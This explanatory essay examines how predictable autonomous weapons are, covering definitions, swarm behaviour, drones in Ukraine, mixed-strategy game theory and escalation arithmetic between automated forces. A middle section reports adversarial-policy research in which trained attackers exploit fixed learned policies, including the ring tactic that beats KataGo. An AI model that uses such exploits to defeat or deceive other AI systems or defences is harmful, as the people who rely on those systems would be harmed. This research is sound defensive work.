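# Unpredictable autonomous weapons: escalation, swarm testing and limits

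## What does it mean for a weapon to be predictable?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. The landmine is an old and crude example. Newer ones include air-defence guns, missiles and drones that attack when sensor readings match a stored description of a target. Armed forces want such weapons because they react faster than people can, keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and leave that enemy little time to work out what is coming. These qualities also make it hard for their own commanders to foresee what the weapons will do. How hard depends partly on what "predictable" means, and the officials, engineers and lawyers who debate this do not all define it the same way.

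### Autonomy and human control

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the standard view. In 2026, government experts at the UN talks on these weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed on similar wording for lethal systems.

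Lundgren and Wood think the standard definition is too broad to be very useful by itself, since it includes landmines, missile interceptors and radar-homing missiles that have been in service for decades. But the narrower definitions have a worse defect. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it owned none. Some scholars require that the system be able to change its own rules in the field. Lundgren and Wood object that no army could properly test such a weapon, so this definition settles in advance whether an autonomous weapon can be predictable, a question the broad definition leaves open.

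Within it, the human's position varies. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sorts systems by what a person can still do once the machine is running:

- A semi-autonomous weapon waits for human approval. The Switchblade 300, a small American drone with a warhead in its body, belongs here: a soldier watches its camera feed, approves the strike and can call it off.
- A supervised weapon acts unless a human stops it. The Phalanx gun on many warships, in its automatic mode, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor stands by to hold its fire.
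- A fully autonomous weapon acts where no human can step in. The usual example is the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, which flies out, searches for radar signals and dives into the source.

The Harpy and the Switchblade are loitering munitions, expendable aircraft that circle over an area until a target appears and then crash into it. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, cite research that found manufacturers in up to 24 countries. They caution that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded the Harpy, the textbook case, in its autonomous mode.

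These labels describe the human's role. They don't measure the machine's intelligence, and they are a poor guide to how predictable it is. A thermostat in an empty house runs fully autonomously, as Scharre points out, yet it is easy to predict. A supervised system, meanwhile, can run too fast for a human to supervise it effectively. Scharre compares this to giving an inattentive passenger the wheel of a self-driving car in dense highway traffic, which he calls "the illusion of control". Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, also treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They describe it as the latitude a system has in how it reaches its goals, and distinguish it from intelligence, the ability to work out the best way of reaching them.

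### Three senses of the word

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), offers the most useful vocabulary. It distinguishes three things that people confuse with one another.

Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance in use matches its performance in testing or earlier use. An engineer can measure it by comparing the hit rate on the test range with the hit rate in later use. Operational predictability is how far someone can foresee the system's individual actions in a given environment and mission. Predictability of effects is how far someone can foresee the results of using the weapon, given the system and its surroundings.

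A system can be predictable in one sense and unpredictable in another, and some operational unpredictability is unavoidable if it is to be useful. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car, which needs autonomy largely because its builders cannot list in advance every stop and turn it will make in a city.

The Harpy shows most clearly how the three senses differ, especially when compared with an older American weapon, the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM). Both home in on radar emissions. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, by Scharre's figures, so the pilot must already know or strongly suspect where the radar is. A Harpy stays up for more than two and a half hours, and its operators need only a rough idea of where radars may be. Bode and Watts quote a trade-press description of the early loitering munitions as hitting targets "that you know are there, but not exactly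 where".

Suppose a commander launches a Harpy, whose seeker worked perfectly in every trial, towards a coastal district where the enemy keeps mobile air-defence radars. After the launch, a radar crew moves into a hospital car park. Forty minutes into the flight, the crew switches on its radar and the Harpy dives into it. Technical predictability was excellent, since the weapon did exactly what it had done on the range. Operational predictability was poor, because the commander knew only that the Harpy would strike a radar somewhere in the district within two and a half hours. Predictability of effects was worse still, because the harm to patients depended on where the crew parked, which the enemy had not yet decided at launch.

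No component failed in this story. A smaller search area or a shorter flight would have changed the outcome, but a better seeker would not. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, accordingly calls for rules that limit how long such weapons may operate and over how wide an area.

Scharre points out that an officer who fires a HARM can ask whether that particular radar stands among houses, while one who launches a Harpy can judge only whether attacking radars in that district is acceptable in general. How long a weapon can search and how large an area it covers matter more than whether the HARM itself counts as autonomous, which is a dispute about labels. Scharre says it does not, because a human picked the radar, while Lundgren and Wood read the standard definition as covering such missiles.

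### Where unpredictability comes from

Sometimes a designer makes a weapon unpredictable on purpose. For example, a drone might choose at random among three routes to its target, each with a probability of one third. A defender who can guard only one route has a one-in-three chance of meeting the drone, whichever route he picks. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy: choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities, so that an opponent cannot anticipate the choice. The drone's owner cannot predict the route either, but knows the odds, can expect about ten drones on each route if thirty set out, and can exclude a fourth route because it crosses a town. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a system's unpredictability is never boundless, since its hardware and software fix the range of things it can do. When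 the randomness is deliberate, the designer has specified that range explicitly.

Learned software is harder to predict. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which are adjusted by training on large sets of examples. An engineer can learn little from reading those weights about what the program will do with a new input. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune gave image-recognition networks pictures that looked to people like television static or wavy lines. The networks labelled them as animals and everyday objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, though they recognised ordinary images about as well as people did. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but the nature of these mistakes still matters. They did not resemble human mistakes, so an operator could not have predicted them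 by asking what might have fooled a person.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of this is in actual weapons. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions in 2023 and found references to artificial intelligence for only two, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

Software that involves no learning or randomness can still surprise its makers in use. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on the jet's first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone involved knew the date line existed, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Bode and Watts cite Holland Michel's view that this kind of risk rises with the complexity of the task, the complexity of the environment, and the number of systems that interact.

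The last of these is why swarms get so much attention. A swarm is a group of robots that adjust their behaviour to one another to carry out a shared task, so each robot is part of every other robot's surroundings. UNIDIR (2020) stresses that people still give the orders and set limits such as the area of operation. Within those limits, the robots' interactions can produce group behaviour that no one programmed into any single robot, known as emergent behaviour. Spazian and colleagues warn of hidden interactions that create feedback loops, and think these interactions are more likely where the systems rely on machine learning. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, describes only certain kinds of swarm as inherently unpredictable. That seems right, because drones that hold a fixed formation are much easier to predict than drones that divide up targets among themselves.

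### Predictable to whom?

The discussion so far has mostly concerned the commander's predictions, but other people also have a stake in what the weapon will do, and they have different information. A claim that a weapon is predictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting. Spazian and colleagues say that predictability and understandability are not "static or universally measurable qualities", because they vary with the environment and with how well the person concerned understands the system.

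The user wants to foresee as much as possible of what the weapon will do while keeping the enemy from doing the same, and has the manuals, test records and mission plan, which the enemy lacks. But the enemy can sometimes predict the weapon's behaviour better than the user can. In the Harpy example, the radar crew knows where its radar is and when it will be switched on. If the crew also knows that Harpies are in the area, it can forecast the place and time of the strike better than the commander who launched the weapon. It can also stage the strike by setting up a cheap transmitter in an empty field for the Harpy to hit. Tricking a system by using knowledge of how it reliably responds is called behavioural exploitation. Here the weapon's technical predictability, which is desirable in testing, helps the enemy.

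Bystanders are the least able to predict what a weapon will do. Patients in a hospital, a fishing crew offshore or the government of a neighbouring country have no test records or mission plan, and may not know that a weapon is overhead. A landmine is the simplest example. Its mechanism is about as predictable as a machine can be, and the soldier who buried it knows where it lies, but a farmer crossing the field ten years later cannot foresee the explosion.

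Making a weapon harder for the enemy to predict does not always make it harder for the user to predict. If the weapon chooses randomly among three acceptable routes, the user loses very little foresight. Opaque software makes a weapon harder for both sides to predict, though perhaps not equally, since an enemy who captures a few specimens and experiments on them may come to know their quirks better than the army that bought them. When the surprise comes from the surroundings, as with the date line, nobody foresees it.

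In a 2021 position quoted by Blanchard and colleagues, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Its concern is indiscriminate harm, so the user must be able to foresee the weapon's effects on bystanders. A weapon could in principle meet that standard and still surprise its target. Deciding in practice which weapons are predictable enough is harder because, as Blanchard and colleagues observe, predictability runs along a spectrum. Mechanical devices with little capacity to adapt are at one end, systems that no sane military would deploy are at the other, and real candidates fall in between.

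A complex autonomous system may behave predictably and safely under most conditions, and Scharre calls it a "common misunderstanding" that such systems are unpredictable. But nobody can confirm how the system will behave under *all* conditions, so its operators do not know the limits of safe operation and cannot make sure they stay within them.

His figures on software errors show why the edge stays hidden. Ordinary commercial software contains some 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, and rigorous internal testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter runs on more than 20 million lines, so even at the best rates it would have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most may never matter, but no list exists of the ones that will. (NASA did reduce the count for the space shuttle to zero, with teams of engineers and a program of about half a million lines.) Holland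 Michel takes a bleaker view of autonomous systems in particular. When UNIDIR released his later study of their data problems, he said that "their failure modes are wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The two positions are compatible, because people can watch a system work for years and be sure it will fail some day without knowing what will cause the failure.

A good service record is evidence only of how a weapon performs in the conditions it has operated in so far. A war against a capable opponent will expose it to other conditions, some of which the opponent will choose because they are new to the weapon.

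### What is in the field in late 2026

News reports use "AI drone" for at least three different abilities. Autonomous navigation gets a vehicle to a place without satellite signals or a pilot. Terminal guidance steers it over the last stretch to a target that a person has already picked, which is useful because jamming often cuts the radio link there. With autonomous target selection, the software picks the target. By the definition above, only this last ability makes a drone an autonomous weapon.

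Most of what reporters describe in Ukraine falls under the first two headings. Militarnyi reported on 2 December 2026 that a Ukrainian brigade and the company TENCORE had tested an AI system that handled navigation for a ground robot during a combat mission (*Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat*). In September 2026 the Ukrainian news agency УНН described AI that helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but that cannot yet fully replace the operator (*Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*).

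The boundary is nevertheless weakening. An interviewee in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a report for Radio Svoboda, was delighted that the software picks out a target a kilometre away and draws a box around it when the operator may not see it at all. An operator who approves a target he cannot make out is still formally in the loop. Bode and Watts were describing such arrangements when they called control "more nominal than meaningful".

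Russia may have gone further. According to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, the drones that struck Kyiv on 2 December used autonomous guidance, and some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. This does not establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Still, much has changed since 2016, when Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons generally did not exist. Both armies now fly drones that rely on AI, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warns that AI could take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027, as Kakissis (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

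Swarms are harder to define, because journalists often apply the word to any large number of drones flying together. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, mentions drone swarms in the wars in the Middle East and Ukraine without saying whether the drones adjusted to one another. That adjustment is what matters for predictability, so a hundred drones each flying a separately planned route are better described as a mass attack.

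The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which buys cheap one-way attack drones, ordered about 30,000 after its first competition and plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of its second, Harper reported in September (*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). The goal is more than 200,000 by 2027. These figures count airframes, and the results that officials publicised concerned sorties and range, so neither measures how many of the drones will select targets for themselves.

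On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of robotic and autonomous systems across the armed forces. An interim team, Project Agincourt, is preparing for the command, which has a target date of 1 October 2027. Congress has not yet passed the legislation needed to establish it.

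## Why would anyone build a weapon to be fast and hard to predict?

A commander who acts again before the enemy has understood his last move has a large advantage. Officers made this argument long before anyone could automate a weapon. The best-known version is from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who lectured on strategy from the 1970s. Boyd said that every decision-maker repeats a cycle of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting, which is known as the OODA loop. In a lecture slide reproduced in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2017), he advised getting inside the adversary's loop because this "will make us appear ambiguous (unpredictable)" and so cause confusion. On this view, speed produces unpredictability because the enemy is always working out a situation that has already changed.

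INFORMS (2010), a society of operations researchers, warned that people often reduce Boyd's work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins", and that Boyd hated oversimplification. The loop also includes orientation, which means making sense of what has been observed, and a side that acts quickly on a false picture of the battle may only make its mistakes sooner.

### Where people are too slow or out of reach

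Missile defence is the clearest case for removing the human operator. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that an interceptor in space might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before the missile separates into decoys and several munitions. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* covers a podcast in March on which he used a similar example. He added on the podcast that a human operator might not be able to identify the target by eye, and that the risk of leaving the engagement to a machine was low because it would happen in space.

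Large salvos make the problem worse. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to check each incoming missile and approve an interception. In 90 seconds he can approve nine. If twenty missiles arrive together, the system can't fire at the other eleven unless it is allowed to fire without his approval. Scharre compares this to chess, where a human working with a program can play better than the program alone if there is time to think. With only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected the time a human needs to be useful to rise as computers improved.

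This argument applies to fewer cases than its advocates sometimes imply. It is strongest when the target is a missile with nobody aboard or nearby. It does little to justify a Harpy, which can circle for hours before it attacks. For weapons like that, the better argument is that the operator may be unable to communicate with them.

Autonomous guidance can get a drone past jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said on 2 December 2026 that Kyiv's defenses jam both satellite navigation and the radio links pilots use to steer drones. Drones with autonomous guidance need neither signal and still get through, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. That day's attack on the capital killed at least nine people. Beskrestnov described the strikes as landing practically "at random", so the drones that escaped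 the jamming may not have been hitting particular targets. Defenders also depend on communication links. In October, interruptions to the Starlink satellite service threatened Ukraine's progress in shooting down jet-powered drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

A drone can resist jamming without being autonomous if it trails a fibre-optic cable, which carries the operator's commands in place of radio. Such drones make up 70 per cent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable keeps a human in charge, but only as far as it reaches. Jamming is therefore a much stronger argument for autonomy in a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres than in one that attacks a trench across a field.

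### A game of high and low

Speed helps against an enemy who needs time to react. Randomness also helps against an enemy who has had months to study the weapon. An invented example shows how much. A drone can approach high or low, and the defender must choose in advance which approach his interceptor will cover. The drone's chance of survival depends on both choices:

| | Interceptor covers high | Interceptor covers low |
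|---|---|---|
| Drone flies high | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Drone flies low | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the drone always flies high, the defender will learn this and cover high, which leaves the drone a 0.2 chance. If it always flies low, the defender will cover low, which leaves it a 0.4 chance. The best fixed choice therefore guarantees a 0.4 chance.

Now let the drone fly high with probability p and low with probability 1 − p. Its chance of survival is:

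- 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p if the interceptor covers high;
- 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p if the interceptor covers low.

The defender will pick whichever is smaller. As p rises, the first expression falls and the second grows, so the drone's guarantee is greatest where they are equal. Setting 0.8 − 0.6p = 0.4 + 0.5p gives 0.4 = 1.1p, so p = 4/11, or about 0.36. Both expressions then equal about 0.58.

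About 58 out of a hundred drones should therefore survive instead of 40, with no improvement to the drones. The defender cannot push survival any lower, even if he knows the whole scheme, including the figure 4/11. He can keep it from going higher by covering high with probability 5/11. The survival rate of 0.58 is called the minimax value of the game, meaning the highest rate the attacker can guarantee and the lowest rate the defender can hold him to.

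The drone gets the full benefit of randomness only if the odds are right. If it tosses a fair coin, the defender can cover high every time and cut its survival probability to 0.5. This weakness is called exploitability, the amount an opponent can gain over the minimax value by playing the best reply. It is 0.18 for a drone that always flies low, 0.08 for one that tosses a fair coin, and zero for one that uses 4/11.

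The individual choices must also stay secret. If the defender captures a drone and works out how its random-number generator picks each approach, he can cover the right one every time. The chance of survival then falls to 4/11 × 0.2 + 7/11 × 0.4, or about 0.33, which is worse than always flying low.

Swarm designers use randomness selectively. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarming* (2025) describes software that keeps each drone in one of several defined states and switches it to another when a particular event occurs. For high-risk events, the designers make the same trigger always produce the same response. For tasks such as searching, they may want "some bounded degree of unpredictability" and let the drone vary its behaviour within a state.

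### How opponents exploit learned behaviour

Unlike the high-low game, an aerial chase has far too many possible positions to solve on paper, so researchers train neural networks by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a reward when it wins, and adjusts its weights to win more often. In self-play, it practises against copies of itself. Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play arrive at a strategy that nobody can exploit, the equivalent of 4/11 in the high-low game, but real training can fall far short of this.

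Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, demonstrated this with simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner's network and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3 per cent as much practice as the original robots had needed. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The new blocker won 86 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for a normal one.

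Blockers that moved randomly or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of the time, so odd behaviour alone was not enough to win. The contortions worked like an optical illusion tailored to the runner's particular network. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 per cent of its games against the contorted blocker, though it did worse than before against normal ones.

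The attack relied on the runner's network staying fixed. An attacker can treat a fixed opponent as part of the environment, which turns a two-player game into a one-player problem, and then search for whatever works. The attack succeeded even though the runner chose its actions partly at random. Gleave and colleagues note that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a network and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. In a weapon, the same precaution would improve technical predictability but also make it easier for an enemy to find and exploit weaknesses in the weapon's behaviour.

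A much stronger program was vulnerable to the same method. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the best publicly available program for the board game Go and far better than any human. Training their adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo, although it played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the tactic from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games.

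KataGo's flaw matters for weapons because an operator who relied on the program's own confidence would have had no warning, and because, as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited the flaw, though enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Further training brought the adversary's win rate against the retrained KataGo from zero back to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence. After nine rounds of attack and repair, another program could beat every earlier attacker, but a newly trained one won 81 per cent of games with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, though it did less well when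 the defender searched further ahead. Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which a human can easily teach a novice to avoid.

*ResTNet* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side. Its redesigned network greatly reduced the ring-building adversary's success rate from about 70 per cent. But that adversary already existed, whereas Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against each defended program, which is closer to what a determined enemy would do.

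Researchers who train drones to chase one another now try to prepare them for unfamiliar strategies. Networks that practise against fixed or scripted opponents often cope badly with such strategies, according to *AgilePE* (2026), which covers one-on-one pursuit between small quadcopters. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes interceptors that spend half their practice against the latest version of the target and half against a growing pool of old versions. Old versions that are harder to beat come up more often. Each is weighted by (1 − x)², where x measures how well the interceptors already do against it, so an opponent they beat half the time gets 25 times the weight of one they beat nine times in ten. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) reports that a varied mixture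 of practice opponents improved performance against unfamiliar ones.

In experiments with the fighting game Street Fighter, reported in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies that had trained against a range of opponents were harder to exploit, but an attacker trained specifically to beat them eventually won more than half the time against every one. A battlefield also has more than two parties, and *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that work through a neutral third agent. Simple retraining was a poor defence against these attacks.

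None of these experiments involved a weapon, and the attackers could practise against the victim as often as they liked, which an enemy might not be able to do. When Wang and colleagues tested their adversary against two other Go programs without retraining it, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against one and 3.5 per cent against the other. An army would probably need captured weapons, stolen software or a close commercial equivalent to practise on. But a trick is easier to use against other systems once a person understands it. The team's Go expert also beat one of those two programs, and other players have since used the ring against several more.

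### Can a weapon be opaque to the enemy and clear to its owner?

Scharre divides effective control over an autonomous system into two abilities. The operator must be able to predict how the system will behave, including the conditions in which it will fail, and must be able to correct it when it goes wrong. Speed removes most of the operator's ability to correct it. If nobody can intervene during the engagement, control depends on what the operator foresaw before launch, so a fast weapon needs to be more predictable to its owner than a slow one.

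The high-low drone can meet this demand. The mission planner can make the random draw before launch and write the result into the flight plan. He then knows exactly where the drone will go, but the enemy still faces odds of 4/11 because the flight plan is secret.

It gets harder for the owner if the drone must choose its altitude in flight, perhaps because it has just detected an interceptor and jamming has cut its link. The owner then knows the odds but not what the drone will choose, so he has to keep his own aircraft out of both altitude bands. If 60 out of 100 drones fly high instead of about 36, something is probably wrong. But he can't tell from a single flight, because a drone that flies high due to a software fault looks just like one that chose to fly high at random, as designed.

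The owner may also be wrong about the table. Suppose the defender has secretly improved his low-altitude interceptor, so that a drone flying low against low cover survives with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4. The drones still fly high 4/11 of the time, as designed, so technical predictability, in the narrow sense of the drones' own behaviour, is perfect. But the owner's forecast of results is badly wrong, because the defender can now cover low and let only about 39 drones in a hundred through, instead of the 58 the owner expected.

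A learning system is harder for its owner to predict than one whose designers set the probability of each action. The owner has to estimate a learning system's probabilities from trials, and the estimates hold only for situations like those in the trials. In a new situation, he may know which actions the hardware and any fixed limits rule out, but not which of the remaining actions the system will take.

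Outsiders found a flaw in the Go program KataGo before its developers did. The developers had the program's weights and complete training history, while the attackers could only feed the network positions and observe its replies. A system this opaque can hide flaws from its owner, which makes it a poor substitute for a randomised flight plan, which hides only a choice that the owner understands.

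### Competition in speed

A government that accepts all this may still feel that it has little choice. Suppose two rivals both want a human to approve every defensive shot. If an attack arrives 60 seconds after detection and the machinery needs 20 seconds to track and fire, the operator has 40 seconds to make a decision that takes 30. If one rival then fields missiles that arrive in 40 seconds, the other side's operator has only 20 seconds. That operator's government can speed up its machinery, let the system fire without approval, or accept that some missiles will get through. It can also buy faster missiles, which won't give its own operator more time but will leave the rival's operator with less. Each government can therefore have a reason to take a step that ends human approval, even if both would prefer to keep it.

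Making a weapon faster doesn't always leave the enemy less time to decide. A faster gun that fires only at incoming missiles doesn't do so directly, though it may do so indirectly by encouraging the enemy to send faster missiles or larger salvos, which in turn require a faster gun.

In United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that a quick but opaque system is far more dangerous in war than a slightly slower one that people can interpret. This is persuasive for decisions about whether to start or widen a war, where a mistake would do much more harm than a few minutes' delay, but less so for a ship's crew with a missile seconds away, because a slightly slower defence may not stop it in time.

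American policy strongly favours speed. "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote in a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, adding that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system does what its owners intend. In January the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy that gives the leading projects six months to produce a first demonstration and requires monthly progress reports. A further strategy, for warships and Marine units, repeats the judgement about alignment, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

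These documents are mostly about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, rather than how quickly a weapon fires. The two are connected because hurried adoption leaves less time to find weaknesses like KataGo's, and a fast weapon leaves less time to recover from them.

Companies that supply the software face the same pressure. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying that today's leading systems "are simply not reliable enough". SecurityWeek reported that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label designed for foreign adversaries, while Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected. Michael said that he had offered scenarios such as a hypersonic missile or a drone swarm, and that Anthropic would grant an exception for each. He wanted general permission instead because he could not foresee every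 use over the next 20 years.

According to The Cipher Brief, Michael said at the May hearing that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of "what's possible by the adversary". That reasoning applies as long as China could field such weapons, even if it hasn't, and Chinese planners can reason the same way about the United States.

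## Why does the danger grow when two such systems face each other?

A faulty weapon operating alone can do harm only until somebody stops it or it runs out of ammunition, and its owner can estimate the maximum harm from the weapon's specifications. When two automated forces fight, the harm also depends on how each responds to the other, and neither owner has the specifications for both.

### How much harm one faulty weapon can do

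Scharre calls this limit the weapon's damage potential. It depends on how destructive each shot is, how fast the weapon fires, how far it can roam, how many rounds it carries, and how long people need to notice the fault and intervene.

Suppose an armed drone starts to mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones. It attacks a vehicle every 10 seconds, and its operators need five minutes to work out what is happening and stop it. Five minutes is 300 seconds, which leaves time for 30 attacks. If the drone carries only 8 missiles, however, it can make no more than 8. If the army has 500 of these drones in the air and all of them have the same flaw, the total rises to 4,000. The general rule is:

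wrong attacks = number of drones × the smaller of (time to stop ÷ time between shots) and (missiles carried)

The drone fires its last missile after 80 seconds, so operators would have to act within that time to save anyone. Cutting their reaction time from five minutes to two would make no difference. Loading four missiles instead of eight would halve the total.

Multiplying by 500 is reasonable for software because identical programs make the same mistake under the same conditions, as those on the eight F-22s did at the date line. It would rarely be reasonable for soldiers. Scharre points out that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at the same time. The figure of 4,000 is a ceiling, which the drones would reach only if all 500 met the triggering conditions before anyone grounded the fleet.

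Requiring human approval for each strike greatly reduces the maximum damage a faulty weapon can do, though it is better at stopping repeated failures than at preventing the first one. Scharre compares several radar-hunting weapons with the same faulty seeker. A Harpy can hit only one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, over an area thousands of miles across. If the same drone needed permission for each strike, its operator could see the first mistake and refuse the second strike. The operator might well approve the first, as an American operator did in 2003 when a Patriot battery shot down a British jet.

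*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 a group of Russian drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia while completely beyond their operators' control. Their software had learned to look for fuel canisters. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near people who were running for shelter, killing three. Moffett calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians. Each drone was at the low end of this scale of damage potential because it could explode only once. But the shared flaw matters more than the single miscalculation, because every drone with the same training would presumably treat fuel canisters as targets.

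### What an opponent adds

A weapon has to work among people who want it to fail, whereas everyone who works at a nuclear power station or flies an airliner wants it to run safely. Scharre calls this additional danger adversarial risk, and it makes the damage calculation above much less reliable.

First, an enemy can make failure more likely. Suppose trials show that a drone misidentifies one vehicle in 10,000, always under some unusual combination of light and shape. That rate assumes the combination arises by chance. An enemy who discovers the combination will try to produce it deliberately, and can wait until as many drones as possible are in the air. This makes it possible to reach the ceiling of 4,000. Hacking and false signals could have the same effect, as could exploiting the drones' behaviour in the way that beat the Go programs.

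An opponent also reduces the time available to react. Faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups, the gun crews that chase drones by road, from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). In six seconds, a crew can't take a second look at an aircraft or call a neighbouring unit, as it could with a minute. The supervisor of an automated gun would have just as little time to notice that the gun had picked the wrong target.

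Finally, a commander can watch what enemy drones do, but he can't see the instructions they follow. If one turns sharply towards the border, it may be avoiding bad weather or starting an attack.

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe how a sensor error could start a fight between two swarms operating close together during a political crisis. Each swarm has to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, because one that waits may be destroyed before it can shoot back. One swarm's sensors misidentify a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, and the swarm fires. The other swarm is now under attack, so its software correctly returns fire, and the first swarm then faces a real attack too. The fighting can continue without another error. Damage potential, which measures the harm from a malfunctioning weapon, is therefore a poor guide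 to what two working systems might do to each other.

### A model of two forces that respond to each other

Simple arithmetic shows how such a clash might fade or grow. Measure each attack by the number of drones in it. Side A has programmed its force to answer every attack with one 0.9 times as large, which its generals regard as restrained. Side B answers each attack with one b times as large, and A does not know b. One exchange consists of a reply from B and then a reply from A, so each exchange multiplies the size of the attack by 0.9 × b. After n exchanges, an opening attack of size S has become:

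S × (0.9 × b)ⁿ

The results after 15 exchanges differ enormously:

| B's response rate (b) | Multiplier per exchange | Size after 15 exchanges (opening attack = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 3.2 |
| 1.3 | 1.17 | 10.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.26 | 32 |

If each exchange takes 20 seconds, 15 exchanges take five minutes, which is how long the operators in the earlier example needed to stop one faulty drone. In that time, an opening attack by 10 drones would shrink to about two if B's rate were 1.0 and grow to about 105 if it were 1.3.

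The clash fades when the two rates multiply to less than 1 and grows when they multiply to more. If A's rate is 0.9, the clash grows when B's rate is above 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A's generals can't tell from their own system's rate whether a clash would grow. The same force, with the same software, would be safe to deploy against one enemy and disastrous against another, because stability depends on both systems.

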